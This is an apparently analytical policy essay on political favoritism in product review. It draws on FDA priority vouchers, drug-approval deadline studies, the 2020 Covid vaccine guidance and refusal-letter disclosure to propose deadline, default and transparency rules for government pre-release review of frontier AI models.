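The voucher program, which the FDA announced in June 2025, brought the agency's leadership into reviews as a matter of routine. Commissioner Marty Makary created it to cut reviews from the usual 10 to 12 months to one or two. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page lists five priorities, at least one of which a product had to serve:

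- responding to a public health crisis, which includes any product with "significant population impact";
- innovative breakthrough therapies;
- large unmet medical needs;
- moving drug development or manufacturing to the United States;
- affordability, including anything that "enhances access to important products."

Almost any important drug could meet one of these criteria, and they offer no way to rank an American-made antibiotic against a gene therapy. That left the choice to the commissioner's office. The FDA could also pick a drug on its own initiative, as it said it had done in December 2025.

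A company could use a voucher for only one product and could not sell it, but the voucher could still be very valuable. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), several drugs won approval at least eight months sooner. The older, sellable vouchers cost at least $45 million in 2026 for each month saved. At that rate, eight months would be worth $360 million, though probably less for an ordinary drug.

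Formally, the program did not change who approved a drug. The usual review team made an independent recommendation and discussed it with a council of senior officials, and the relevant FDA center made the final decision under the normal legal standards. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, accused the agency of ceding review decisions to political appointees. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the council's records. Even if the council never overruled a scientist, it could have changed the order in which scientists reviewed drugs.

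Presidential priorities have openly influenced the voucher program at least once. On April 18, 2026, President Trump ordered the health department to speed up access to treatments for serious mental illness. Six days later, the FDA gave vouchers to three companies, two developing psilocybin for depression and one methylone for post-traumatic stress disorder. An elected president may set priorities among diseases, and the order applied to a whole field, but favoritism could have affected which companies the FDA chose within that field.

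The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by the time Makary left in May 2026, and it has awarded none since. Reuters counts 12 approvals among the drugs that received vouchers, five of them after he left, though the FDA's page lists 11 approval announcements.

On November 12 Reuters, citing six sources and internal documents, reported that the FDA had shelved the program and that the council had gone dormant, according to pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026). One source said that FDA leaders had told companies they could still apply but that their applications would not advance. Health department spokesperson Emily Hilliard disputed the report, saying that the pilot is ongoing and that the FDA is using comments from a June hearing to refine it. Both accounts could be true if the program still accepts applications but does not act on them.

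Nine drugs remain in the program, and career scientists have taken back control of their review schedules. One is a psilocybin treatment from Compass Pathways, which finished submitting its application only days before the report. Companies that planned around a two-month review may now wait much longer, and they have little basis for complaint because the promise depended on one commissioner.

The loss may be small for some of them. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, called the program "the worst of both worlds" because it risked political influence while many of its drugs might have qualified for other fast routes. In a later case that supports her view, daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug with a voucher, won approval without going before the council, on a timeline typical of breakthrough cancer drugs.

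### Appeals to the White House

Some vouchers were part of wider deals. STAT's *Pharma lobbyists focus on a surprising new target* (Payne and Lawrence, 2026) reports that the White House offered EMD Serono a speedy review and tariff relief if it lowered the prices of its fertility drugs. Eli Lilly received three vouchers for agreeing to cut the prices of its weight-loss drugs.

Such deals are favoritism, even when the government makes them openly and the public gains, because a drug's price is not evidence of its safety or effectiveness. The discount need not even apply to the drug that gets the faster review. A competitor with an equally good drug and nothing to offer the White House has to wait longer. There is still a reasonable case for the deals, since patients get cheaper drugs and affordability was one of the published priorities. A price cut can also let more people benefit from a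 quick approval.

Lilly reportedly used its pricing agreement to press for a product that had no voucher. Four FDA officials told Payne and Lawrence that Lilly's representatives repeatedly mentioned the agreement in meetings about the KwikPen, a multidose injector for its weight-loss drug. They also said the commissioner's office kept asking about the status of the decision. The FDA approved the KwikPen in January 2026. Lilly said it supports the FDA taking the time it needs, and Hilliard said the approval "reflected the consensus of the primary review team of career agency scientists."

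Hilliard's statement answers only part of the allegation. A team can agree that a product deserves approval and still approve it sooner because the commissioner's office keeps calling. Determining whether the calls sped up the review would require comparing their dates with the dates on which reviewers finished each part of their work.

In February 2026 FDA leaders told Moderna that they would not review its application for a new flu shot. Two people familiar with the matter said that Moderna's lobbyists then complained to the White House. The FDA later agreed to review the application. Politico and CNN reported that the White House had intervened, but a White House spokesman denied it.

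Even if the White House did intervene, it may have corrected a bad decision. Lobbyists told Payne and Lawrence that companies were not pushing substandard products and only wanted a fair hearing from an unpredictable agency. That defense is partly persuasive, since the refusal itself may have been political. But a small company with no White House contacts could not get the same refusal corrected this way.

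Companies are paying for access. Pharmaceutical lobbying rose from $391 million in 2024 to $452 million in 2025, the largest one-year increase on record. Three lobbying firms close to the White House took in nearly $11.7 million from drug companies, up from $2.2 million a year earlier. One lobbyist said the old rule was "if it's FDA, leave it alone."

Companies may be wrong to believe that this spending helps. Another lobbyist said it was unclear whether the new strategies had worked, and a White House official called approaching the White House "a bad bet." Companies might keep paying anyway. Representative Jake Auchincloss, whose Boston-area district has many drug companies, compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by making a separate deal, although all would do better if they refused together. He said the companies could have lobbied together for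 a stable FDA but went to the White House one by one.

The table separates the firmest evidence in each episode from what remains disputed.

| Episode | Firmest evidence | Still alleged, inferred or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B | Sworn testimony, a congressional investigation and two court rulings | The exact role of the White House; whether confirmation votes alone explain the timing in 2006 |
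| Vouchers for price cuts | Payne and Lawrence report the exchanges with EMD Serono and Lilly as fact | Whether the same drugs would have won vouchers without a deal |
| Lilly's KwikPen | The FDA approved it without a voucher | Four unnamed officials describe pressure; the health department credits career scientists |
| Moderna's flu shot | The FDA refused to review it, then agreed to | News reports credit the White House, which denies involvement |
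| End of the voucher program | No new awards since May 2026 | Unnamed sources say the FDA has shelved it; the health department says it continues |

Only the Plan B case has been tested in court, and that took years. The recent accounts depend mostly on unnamed people, some of whom may have resented the new leadership. But several separate sources describe the same pattern, and the government has published few records that could prove them wrong.

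### Trading across powers in AI review

The EMD Serono bargain combined drug prices, tariffs and review speed. The government has at least as much to bargain with when it deals with an AI developer. It reviews models before release, buys them, controls exports and can label a company a supply-chain risk, which threatens the company's government business.

AI review is also less insulated from politics than drug review. To influence a drug decision, the White House had to intervene in an agency with its own scientists and a habit of independence. In AI review, White House offices approach developers directly. The National Security Agency, which decides which models are covered, belongs to the Defense Department, which buys AI models and is Anthropic's opponent in court. The Commerce Department was involved in both the Fable 5 export controls and the GPT-5.6 talks, so an official who wanted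 to link two negotiations might already be involved in both.

Nobody would have to make a threat. In the invented example from the first section, a one-month hold on the leading developer alone costs it $60 million. Suppose the government wants the developer to accept an unwelcome contract term, and the developer sees a one-in-three chance that refusing will bring such a hold. Its expected loss from refusing is

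1/3 × $60 million = $20 million

It should therefore accept any term that costs it less than $20 million. The official has asked for nothing improper, and there is no message for an investigator to find.

Auchincloss's dilemma would be worse for frontier AI developers because they compete for the same customers, while drug companies often work on different diseases and can ignore one another's delays. In the same example, a developer gains $35 million when the government delays only its rival for a month. Each developer therefore has more reason to make a separate deal and to fear that a rival already has.

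Officials might trade approval for a concession in a separate dispute. Suppose government testers finish with a model after 12 days and find nothing serious. Officials then leave the developer's list of trusted partners unanswered for five weeks while another department argues with the company about how the military may use its products. Two days after the company gives way, officials approve the list, though nothing about the model has changed.

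| What to examine | Would suggest a trade | Would count against one |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The review moves when a contract or trade dispute moves, with no new test results | The review moves when tests finish or the developer fixes a problem |
| Conditions for release | The developer must change its prices, contract terms or political conduct | The developer must change the model's safeguards, security or release plan |
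| People | Contract or trade negotiators ask about the review or set its pace | Reviewers set the pace, and negotiators learn the result afterward |
| Other developers | Companies in disputes wait longer than others with similar models | Companies in disputes wait no longer, and companies on good terms also face holds |

Dates alone are weak evidence of political influence, because the government deals with these companies constantly. Suppose a developer has ten important dealings with the government in a year, and an investigator treats any review decision within a week before or after one of them as suspicious. Those windows could cover as many as 20 of the year's 52 weeks, so a review with no political influence would have up to a 38 percent chance of looking suspicious. In the invented case, the missing test results are stronger evidence than the two-day gap.

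The same fact can also properly affect both a military purchase and a review. If a developer stores its models so carelessly that a spy could steal them, the military has good reason not to buy from the company, and reviewers have good reason to ask more questions. An investigator would have to ask whether the fact that slowed the review is relevant to the model's risk, as a security failure is but a refusal to lower prices is not.

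Barber and Diestre's trade-off suggests that investigators should also compare how broad a launch each developer is allowed. Two developers might both wait 30 days, after which one may serve 200 partners and the other 20. An investigator who compared only the dates would find equal treatment. A developer might also accept a narrower launch in exchange for an earlier one, as drug companies seem to do, and the same investigator would mistake its quick review for a favor.

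By these tests, the public evidence from June 2026 leans against a simple trade. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 while Anthropic's contract dispute was still unresolved, and GPT-5.6 had a restricted launch even though OpenAI held a classified contract. The most useful evidence would show whether anyone involved in the contract dispute also took part in the decision to impose or lift the controls, but the government has not published it.

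## Setting deadlines and deciding what happens when they pass

An official can leave a developer's list of trusted partners unanswered for five weeks because no rule sets a deadline for answering. With a deadline, the delay would be on record once the date passed, and the official would have to explain it or decide. The applicant could also plan a launch around the date.

But a reviewer who is short of time may approve a product without finishing the work, refuse it on weak grounds, or ask a needless question to gain a few more weeks. US drug review has run under deadlines with real consequences since 1992, which has produced a good deal of evidence about hasty approvals but much less about hasty refusals and needless questions.

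### What the 1992 user fee law changed

From 1962 the law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a new drug, but the agency faced few consequences for missing the limit. In 1991 the average review took 33 months. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave the agency fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The goal was six months for priority drugs and twelve for standard ones, and Congress cut the standard goal to ten months in 1997. In those years the clock started when the company submitted its application; it now starts 60 days later. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

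The fees also paid for more reviewers, who might have shortened reviews without any deadline. In Carpenter, Chernew and Smith's (2003) staffing study of 843 applications from 1977 to 2000, the amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from industry. They found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 added staff, so about 420 extra people would account for the whole 14-month fall. That rate can't hold indefinitely. The FDA's drug center grew by about 1,350 people between 1981 and 2005, which at that rate would have cut the average review by 45 months.

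More staff can't explain why approvals bunched at particular points in the review. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) followed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 month by month. Before the law set deadlines, approvals of standard drugs didn't surge at ten or twelve months. They surged in month twelve under the twelve-month deadline, then in month ten after Congress moved the deadline to ten months. The drop after the ten-month deadline was not statistically significant, but it is hard to see what besides the deadline would make the surge move with it.

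No law requires the FDA to meet these dates, but it usually does. Agencies often miss deadlines that Congress sets by law. R Street's *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says* counts about 1,400 missed out of 2,684 over 20 years, with little consequence. Those deadlines were for writing regulations, not reviewing products, but the FDA also missed its statutory deadline for reviewing Barr Laboratories' generic drugs, and the court ordered no remedy.

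The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* distinguishes nonbinding time frames, hard deadlines, and deadlines with a penalty for missing them. The user fee dates had weak legal force but a strong penalty, because the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that lateness on any single drug mainly hurt the agency's reputation. The designer of a review should therefore worry less about a deadline's legal status than about who will notice if officials miss it and whether those officials have enough staff to meet it.

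### Are last-minute approvals less safe?

A 2008 study by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine compared the timing of FDA approvals from 1950 to 2004 with later safety problems, according to Harvard Magazine. Once the 1992 law was in force, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug during the last two months before the deadline as at other points in the review.

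Drugs approved in those two months were three times as likely to leave the market later. They were also two to seven times as likely to receive a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. They did not look riskier before approval; for example, they were no more likely than other drugs to be the first of their kind.

FDA officials, including Clark Nardinelli, challenged these findings in the same journal. In the 2012 study, Carpenter and his new co-authors answered part of the challenge with data from a longer period. Their safety analysis covered 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. The ranges in the table come from the study's published standard errors.

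| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, compared with other drugs | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The range for withdrawals is wide because withdrawals are rare, so the true effect could be modest or very large. Carpenter and colleagues also compared last-minute approvals with closely matched drugs. None of their checks showed last-minute approvals to be significantly safer. The dispute continued, and Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli contested the 2012 study too in *Time Enough for Safety*.

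The comparison may overstate the danger of last-minute approval. Many drugs approved long after the deadline had first received a letter listing their deficiencies, which the company then fixed, so they may look safer partly because of that second round. More time would have helped whether the problem was a rushed review or the lack of a second round, but a regulator can get a second round by sending more drugs back, without lengthening the deadline.

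A rushed review can also do harm when the decision to approve is correct. Near the end of a review, FDA staff settle the drug's label, including its warnings and which patients shouldn't take it. In a 2003 government survey, staff worried that deadlines made them rush this step. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before the agency's outside advisers. In AI review, the decisions most at risk of being rushed at the last minute would probably be those about safeguards and limits on who gets access.

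A broader comparison provides similar but weaker evidence. Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval*, describes a study of 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. Of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law, 26.7 later received a black box warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 before it. Wolfe, a co-author of the study and a longtime critic of the FDA, accepts that it could not show that the fees caused the increase. Better methods of detecting side effects could also have raised the later figure.

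Still, in a 1998 survey of the FDA's medical officers, 12 named 25 drugs that they had reviewed and thought the agency had approved too quickly. Eight of the 39 new drugs approved in 1997 were eventually withdrawn for safety reasons. Wolfe considers none of the eight a breakthrough, so patients probably gained little from getting them early.

### Bunching without a formal deadline

Regulators also rush when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. About 19 percent came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. The researchers knew of no year-end quota at any of these regulators, and the regulators'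 official time limits differed.

In the American and European data, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of side effects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers were trying to finish pending reviews before the year ended. The December surge in approvals was bigger in years when regulators had approved few drugs earlier, and the drugs in those bigger surges had more side effects.

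The researchers tested other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, so reviewers don't seem to have saved the hardest cases for the end of the year. Companies also don't seem to have timed weak applications to reach tired reviewers, because US drugs due for a decision in December had no more side effects than the rest. Popular drugs attract more reports of side effects, but the US result held after the researchers adjusted for how widely each drug was used.

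Cohen and colleagues estimate the toll at between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year. That figure is uncertain because a side-effect report records only a suspicion that the drug caused a death. They also concede that faster approval might benefit the public overall if regulators are usually too strict. Even then, relaxing the standard only in December would make no sense.

They propose that a regulator either cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months or hold drugs approved in a rush for a second look in January. The cap would create a new opportunity for favoritism, because someone would have to choose which finished products wait until the next month. A second look seems better suited to AI, where there are too few reviews for a monthly average to mean much.

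### Why a bigger penalty can cause many more errors

*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer 2009) adds a deadline to Carpenter's model of drug review. The regulator gets a bonus for approving a product by a set date, which has the same effect as a penalty for being late. The bonus lowers the amount of evidence the regulator requires. When the date passes, the requirement jumps back up, so approvals stop for a while.

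They prove that a larger bonus shortens reviews on average but leads the regulator to approve more products that it should have held. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that doubling the penalty could quadruple the error, or worse. In the paper's simulations, however, the error rate barely changed at low bonuses, climbed steeply between 11 and 13 on the model's scale, and then leveled off. A legislature could therefore try a small penalty, see no harm, raise it slightly, and get many bad approvals.

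This can happen in the invented stopping example. Four weeks of testing without finding a problem lower the risk of a newcomer's product from 20 percent to 7.3 percent, still above the 4 percent at which the reviewer would normally release it. Three more weeks of testing would prevent 4.2 units of harm on average but lose 2.9 units through delay, a net gain of 1.3 units.

Suppose the review has a four-week deadline, and missing it brings the reviewer criticism that counts as a penalty of 1 unit. The reviewer still does better to keep testing, so the deadline changes nothing. If the penalty is 2, the reviewer does better to release the product on time, and out of every 1,000 such products, 63 dangerous ones reach the public instead of 27. Raising the penalty to 4 makes no further difference to these products. Above 4.3, the reviewer also releases products that began with a 30 percent risk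 on time, and out of every 1,000 of those, 95 dangerous ones reach the public instead of 23.

The model gives a bonus only for approval, so it leaves out another way the FDA can meet a goal date, which is to send a letter of deficiencies. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a refusal just before the deadline often returns the work to the company and carries much less risk for the agency's reputation. Their sample contained only approved drugs, so it can't show how many companies received such a refusal because their reviewer had run out of time.

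Deadlines can also make waiting times less predictable. Suppose that without a deadline every review takes between 10 and 14 months, with an average of 12. With a deadline, 70 percent of the decisions come at month six. The other 30 percent miss the deadline, become less urgent and take 18 months. The average falls to 9.6 months, but the waits of two similar firms may now differ by a year. A firm whose review just missed the deadline may suspect favoritism even if no official has favored anyone.

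Carpenter and Grimmer found some sign of this at the FDA. Between 1988 and 2002, the average approval time for priority drugs fell by more than five months, but approval times became more varied even as the agency nearly doubled its staff. They acknowledge other possible causes and don't claim that deadlines do more harm than good, since patients benefit from every good drug that arrives sooner.

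### Designing the clock

#### Length

A shorter deadline can make decisions slower. In one set of Carpenter and Grimmer's simulations, with the same bonus each time, the average review took 64 periods when the deadline fell at period 10 and 35 when it fell at period 30. Reviewers couldn't gather enough evidence by the early deadline, so they missed it and then had no reason to hurry.

The deadline should therefore allow enough time for an honest review of an unfamiliar firm. In the stopping example, a four-week limit does not affect the known firm, so all the extra risk comes from the newcomer's products. A review that misses its deadline also needs a second one, or it will drag on.

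#### What starts the clock

If the review period starts when a firm first makes contact, the firm can submit half an application and use up the period while it finishes the rest. But starting it only when officials declare the application complete lets them delay a firm by withholding that declaration. The FDA's 60-day limit for accepting an application handles this problem reasonably well. A reviewer of AI systems could use a shorter limit, such as five working days to name any item missing from a fixed list, after which the submission would count as complete.

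#### What may stop it

Reviewers sometimes need an answer from the developer before they can go on, and a developer that answers slowly shouldn't benefit from the delay. The rule should pause the clock until the answer arrives rather than restart it. Suppose a reviewer with a 30-day limit asks a question on day 29 and the developer answers two days later. If the question pauses the clock, the review ends on day 32. If the answer starts a new 30-day period, the review ends on day 61, so even a trivial question can double the wait.

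To pause the clock, reviewers should also have to put their question in writing and explain there how the answer could affect the decision. The clock should keep running while they wait for another government office to reply, because the developer has no control over that delay.

#### Who may extend it

Someone other than the reviewer should approve any extension, because a deadline is optional if the reviewer can extend it. Each review should get at most one extension, for a fixed period and with a written reason. The FDA already limits the length and number of its extensions for major new studies.

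If developers can agree to extensions, officials can ask for that agreement in a way that is hard to refuse. After the Fable 5 shutdown, few developers would hold the government to its 30-day deadline. Reviewers should record these agreed extensions along with the others, or the official figures will show every review finishing on time.

### The default rule

The default rule determines what happens if officials don't decide by the deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling its drug after the waiting period unless the FDA objected. In the late 1950s, according to the Harvard Gazette, the agency approved most new medicines within a few months. It also had less to check then, because the law did not yet require proof that a drug worked.

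Under that default, keeping thalidomide off the American market depended on one stubborn reviewer. The application reached the FDA in September 1960 and went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly told the company its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later.

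An official today could use the same tactic to punish a firm, and an observer who saw only the dates could not tell the two cases apart. Kelsey had real doubts about safety and put them in writing. A rule that allowed only short pauses would have forced the FDA to either refuse thalidomide on the evidence it had or let it onto the market.

In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it. The agency had previously risked letting a dangerous drug onto the market if it missed a deadline, but now a late review meant lost sales for the company instead. The average review eventually reached 33 months, though longer trials and harder questions were part of the reason.

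The table compares three default rules for 1,000 products from newcomers in the stopping example, with a four-week limit. Of these products, 800 are safe, and the reviewer has not finished with any of them by the deadline.

| If no decision comes in four weeks (invented figures) | Dangerous products released | When the safe products come out | What an official can do by staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
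| The product is released | 63 | After four weeks | Help a favored firm avoid further testing |
| The product stays on hold while testing continues | 27 | After seven weeks, if the reviewer finishes | Hurt a firm by never finishing |
| The application fails and the firm must reapply | None yet | Only after a new application | Send a firm back to the start |

Default release suits a newcomer that is as safe as the known firm, but the reviewer can't tell which newcomers are that safe. If newcomers as a group are as risky as the reviewer believes, holding their products for more testing beats default release by 1.3 units per product.

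That advantage disappears if nobody does the testing. Holding a product untested in a queue for three weeks adds 3 units of waiting for the public and prevents no harm. Default hold therefore makes sense only for an agency with enough staff to use the extra time. An agency with too few reviewers will cause long waits under default hold, but switching to default release would let products out untested.

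Under either default, an official can favor a firm without signing anything. Officials should therefore have to sign a statement at the deadline, saying which tests they finished, which they didn't and why.

The choice should also depend on how easily officials can reverse a release. As the Fable 5 shutdown showed, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although this doesn't undo any harm already done. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Default release is therefore easier to defend for models that developers host, especially if early access goes to a limited group. If open-weight models ever come under review, default hold would be the safer rule for the most capable ones.

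### The 30-day window

The 30-day limit in the June 2026 executive order leaves most of these questions open. The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to trusted partners, and the text in the Federal Register has no rule for pauses, extensions or a test still running on day 30.

Because the program is voluntary, a developer can on paper release its model if day 30 passes without an answer. OpenAI's wait for clearance of GPT-5.6 suggests that in practice the developer may be expected to hold it, so a developer without an answer has to guess which default applies. One with good contacts can call and ask whether anyone would object, while a newcomer without them may wait several more weeks to be safe. An unclear default can therefore favor well-connected firms even if officials treat every caller the same.

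Officials could fix much of this without a new law. They could count the 30 days from when the developer provides working access and the documents on a standard list. If officials had not objected in writing by day 30, the developer could go ahead with the agreed partners. The partner stage would also need an end date, because otherwise officials could meet the first deadline and move the delay into that stage.

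Thirty days may still be too short for a model with unfamiliar abilities. If testers often need longer, the remedy is to hire more of them or set a longer limit for a defined class of models. Otherwise the extra time will come from informal requests, which leave the least evidence.

### Amodei's proposed waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a wait with a different purpose. The legislation he outlines includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," meaning a loop in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. A company that had trained a much stronger model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* is much shorter than the proposed legal wait.

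The order sets a maximum of 30 days, which protects developers from slow officials, while Amodei proposes a minimum of 60 to 90 days, which is meant to protect the public from hasty developers. The order covers release to other organizations, but Amodei's proposal covers use inside the company, where a model could speed up research even if it is never sold. The two periods could overlap, with government testers examining a model while its developer waits to use it internally.

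Unlike a deadline, a minimum wait does not require an official to decide by a certain date, so nobody has to rush and no default rule is needed. It also leaves less room for favoritism, as long as every company waits the same number of days.

It is less clear how much a waiting period would improve safety. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because companies continued their research with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. These figures depend heavily on the forecasting model. The value of the wait also depends on whether the time is used for careful testing that could reveal a danger.

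Officials would still have some discretion. Someone must decide when a model is strong enough to trigger the wait, and a company whose new model falls just below the line could use it at once. If the law also let officials set each company's wait anywhere from 60 to 90 days, they could give one developer a 30-day head start over its rival, which is the length of the whole testing window in the executive order.

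## Publishing the criteria and the reasons for decisions

A deadline limits how long officials can take, but they can still ask one firm for more evidence than another or hold similar products to different standards. Published criteria make both harder. Officials who have to announce a standard before they know who will apply can't easily write it to suit a friend. Outsiders can then compare each decision with the standard and with decisions on other firms' products.

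Published criteria also help an honest official. In the hypothetical stopping example, a newcomer waits seven weeks and a known firm waits four, which looks like favoritism to anyone who sees only the dates. The newcomer would know why it was waiting if the reviewer had announced beforehand that every product's risk must fall below 4 percent, and that first-time applicants start at 20 percent because the agency has no record of their work. It could then try to show that 20 percent was too high.

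Publishing the criteria and the reasons for decisions works only if the criteria are specific enough for a decision to violate them. The priorities for the FDA's national priority vouchers were so broad that hardly any award could have violated them. But developers can evade precise rules, and the rules can become outdated. Suppose a government reviews every AI model that solves at least 12 of 40 hacking tasks. A developer whose model solves 13 could weaken it slightly, release it without review and restore the skill in an update. The rule could also become outdated within a year if every new model can solve 12 of the tasks by then.

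### The 2020 standard for Covid-19 vaccines

In the autumn of 2020, COVID-19 vaccine makers were still running their trials, and President Trump was promising a breakthrough as early as October, before the election on November 3. The FDA could allow early use of a vaccine through an emergency use authorization, which requires less evidence than full approval. Among other things, officials must find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. That standard is loose enough that they could probably have defended a wide range of authorization dates.

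The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) was much more specific. Before authorizing a vaccine, the agency expected:

- an estimated efficacy of at least 50 percent, with the bottom of the statistical range above 30 percent;
- a median follow-up of at least two months, meaning that at least half of the participants had gone two months or longer since their final dose;
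- safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people for at least a month after that dose;
- in general, five or more severe Covid-19 cases in the placebo group, to help check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse;
- a public meeting of outside advisers about that particular vaccine.

To meet the two-month minimum by election day, a company would have had to give half of its participants their final dose by about September 3. Moderna had agreed to wait until at least late November, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines* (2020).

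The New York Times' *White House Blocks New Coronavirus Vaccine Guidelines* reports that the FDA sent its draft to the White House budget office on September 21. Two days later Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, questioned the need for two months of data and objected that stricter advice would change the rules mid-trial. He also suggested that career scientists had too much influence over the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn. Trump told reporters the same day, "We may or may not approve it." The draft then stalled in Meadows's office. The White House could hold it partly because a 2019 executive order had tightened control over agencies' nonbinding guidance. A senior official confirmed the block to the Associated Press and said the White House saw "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement.

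On the morning of October 6, the FDA found another way to publish its advice to vaccine makers, putting five pages of it into the briefing papers for an advisory committee meeting, according to Mezher (2020) in *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*. Hours later the budget office cleared the full guidance, which surprised top FDA officials, Zimmer and Weiland (2020) reported. In GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020), two unnamed administration officials said that the guidance had gone through review and that nobody had blocked it. Their account is hard to reconcile with what the senior official had said the day before.

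Meadows had a point about changing the rules. A regulator should ideally set its standard before it knows the applicants, but by September 2020 the FDA knew which companies were ahead, and a minimum follow-up period delayed them most. But the companies already knew what the agency wanted. Health secretary Alex Azar told a House panel that the guidance would be consistent with letters the FDA had sent to manufacturers.

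The FDA's vaccine reviewers also gave reasons for the two-month follow-up that were unrelated to the election. *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020) explains that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks of vaccination, so two months leaves time to notice and assess them. Early antibody responses peak within about four weeks, so a shorter follow-up might also miss protection starting to fade. The World Health Organization had proposed a minimum of three months.

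The FDA authorized no vaccine until December 11, after the election, when it authorized the one from Pfizer and BioNTech, which its advisers had discussed in public. Publishing the guidance may not have caused the wait, because the makers already had their letters and some, including Johnson & Johnson, had said they would follow the FDA's recommendations whatever the White House did. But officials can relax a private standard more easily than a published one. If the guidance had stayed private, they could have told the leading company that six weeks was enough, and its competitors might never have known. Once the guidance was published on October 6, anyone who knew a trial's dosing dates could spot such an exception.

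The guidance still left officials some discretion, because it was nonbinding and the FDA planned to judge each vaccine "case by case." Peter Marks, the agency's top vaccine regulator, said in an interview that a median of seven weeks would not be an issue. Because he said this publicly, every manufacturer knew about the extra week of leeway. The agency replaced the guidance in February 2021 and again in May, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021). Dated public revisions let a regulator update its criteria but make it hard to change them quietly for one applicant.

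### Reasons for approvals and refusals

Outsiders also need to know how officials applied the criteria. When the FDA approves a drug, the U.S. Code (2011) requires it to publish a summary review within 48 hours, unless the summary needs redactions, and the full file within 30 days if the active ingredient is new. The summary must record disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final. They can still overrule a skeptical reviewer, but competitors can read about the disagreement afterward.

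This duty covers only approvals, so it would not have forced the FDA to explain its 2004 refusal of Plan B. Until 2025 the agency generally kept a refusal letter secret unless it later approved the drug, so the public had to rely on what companies disclosed. A BMJ study compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases included only 14 percent of the FDA's reasons. Companies issued no release for 18 percent of the letters, according to The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason* (2015). AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge* notes that seven letters cited high death rates among trial participants, but only one press release mentioned the deaths.

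Companies disclose even less when the FDA refuses to accept an application for review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* reports that applicants never disclosed 84.5 percent of these letters. An official who wanted to delay a firm at this stage could probably expect the firm not to disclose the delay.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters. In September it posted 89 more and promised to release future letters promptly. Analysts in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* say companies have since become more candid, though one of them had not yet seen anyone measure the effect. The letters also provide some evidence about favoritism. Disc Medicine's drug bitopertin had a national priority voucher, but the FDA refused to approve the drug in February 2026, and the reasons became public. This shows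 that a voucher did not guarantee approval, though one refusal isn't enough to rule out favoritism in the voucher program.

The policy's legal basis was weak. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) warned that it appeared to break the agency's own confidentiality rules. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned against the policy, listing confidential details that the FDA had failed to redact. The agency stopped releasing letters that month but confirmed the pause only in July, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Days later it posted 14 more, according to BioSpace's *FDA posts new rejection letters days after confirming pause*. On November 12, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the releases appeared to have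 stopped. This could be a new pause or a continuation of the first.

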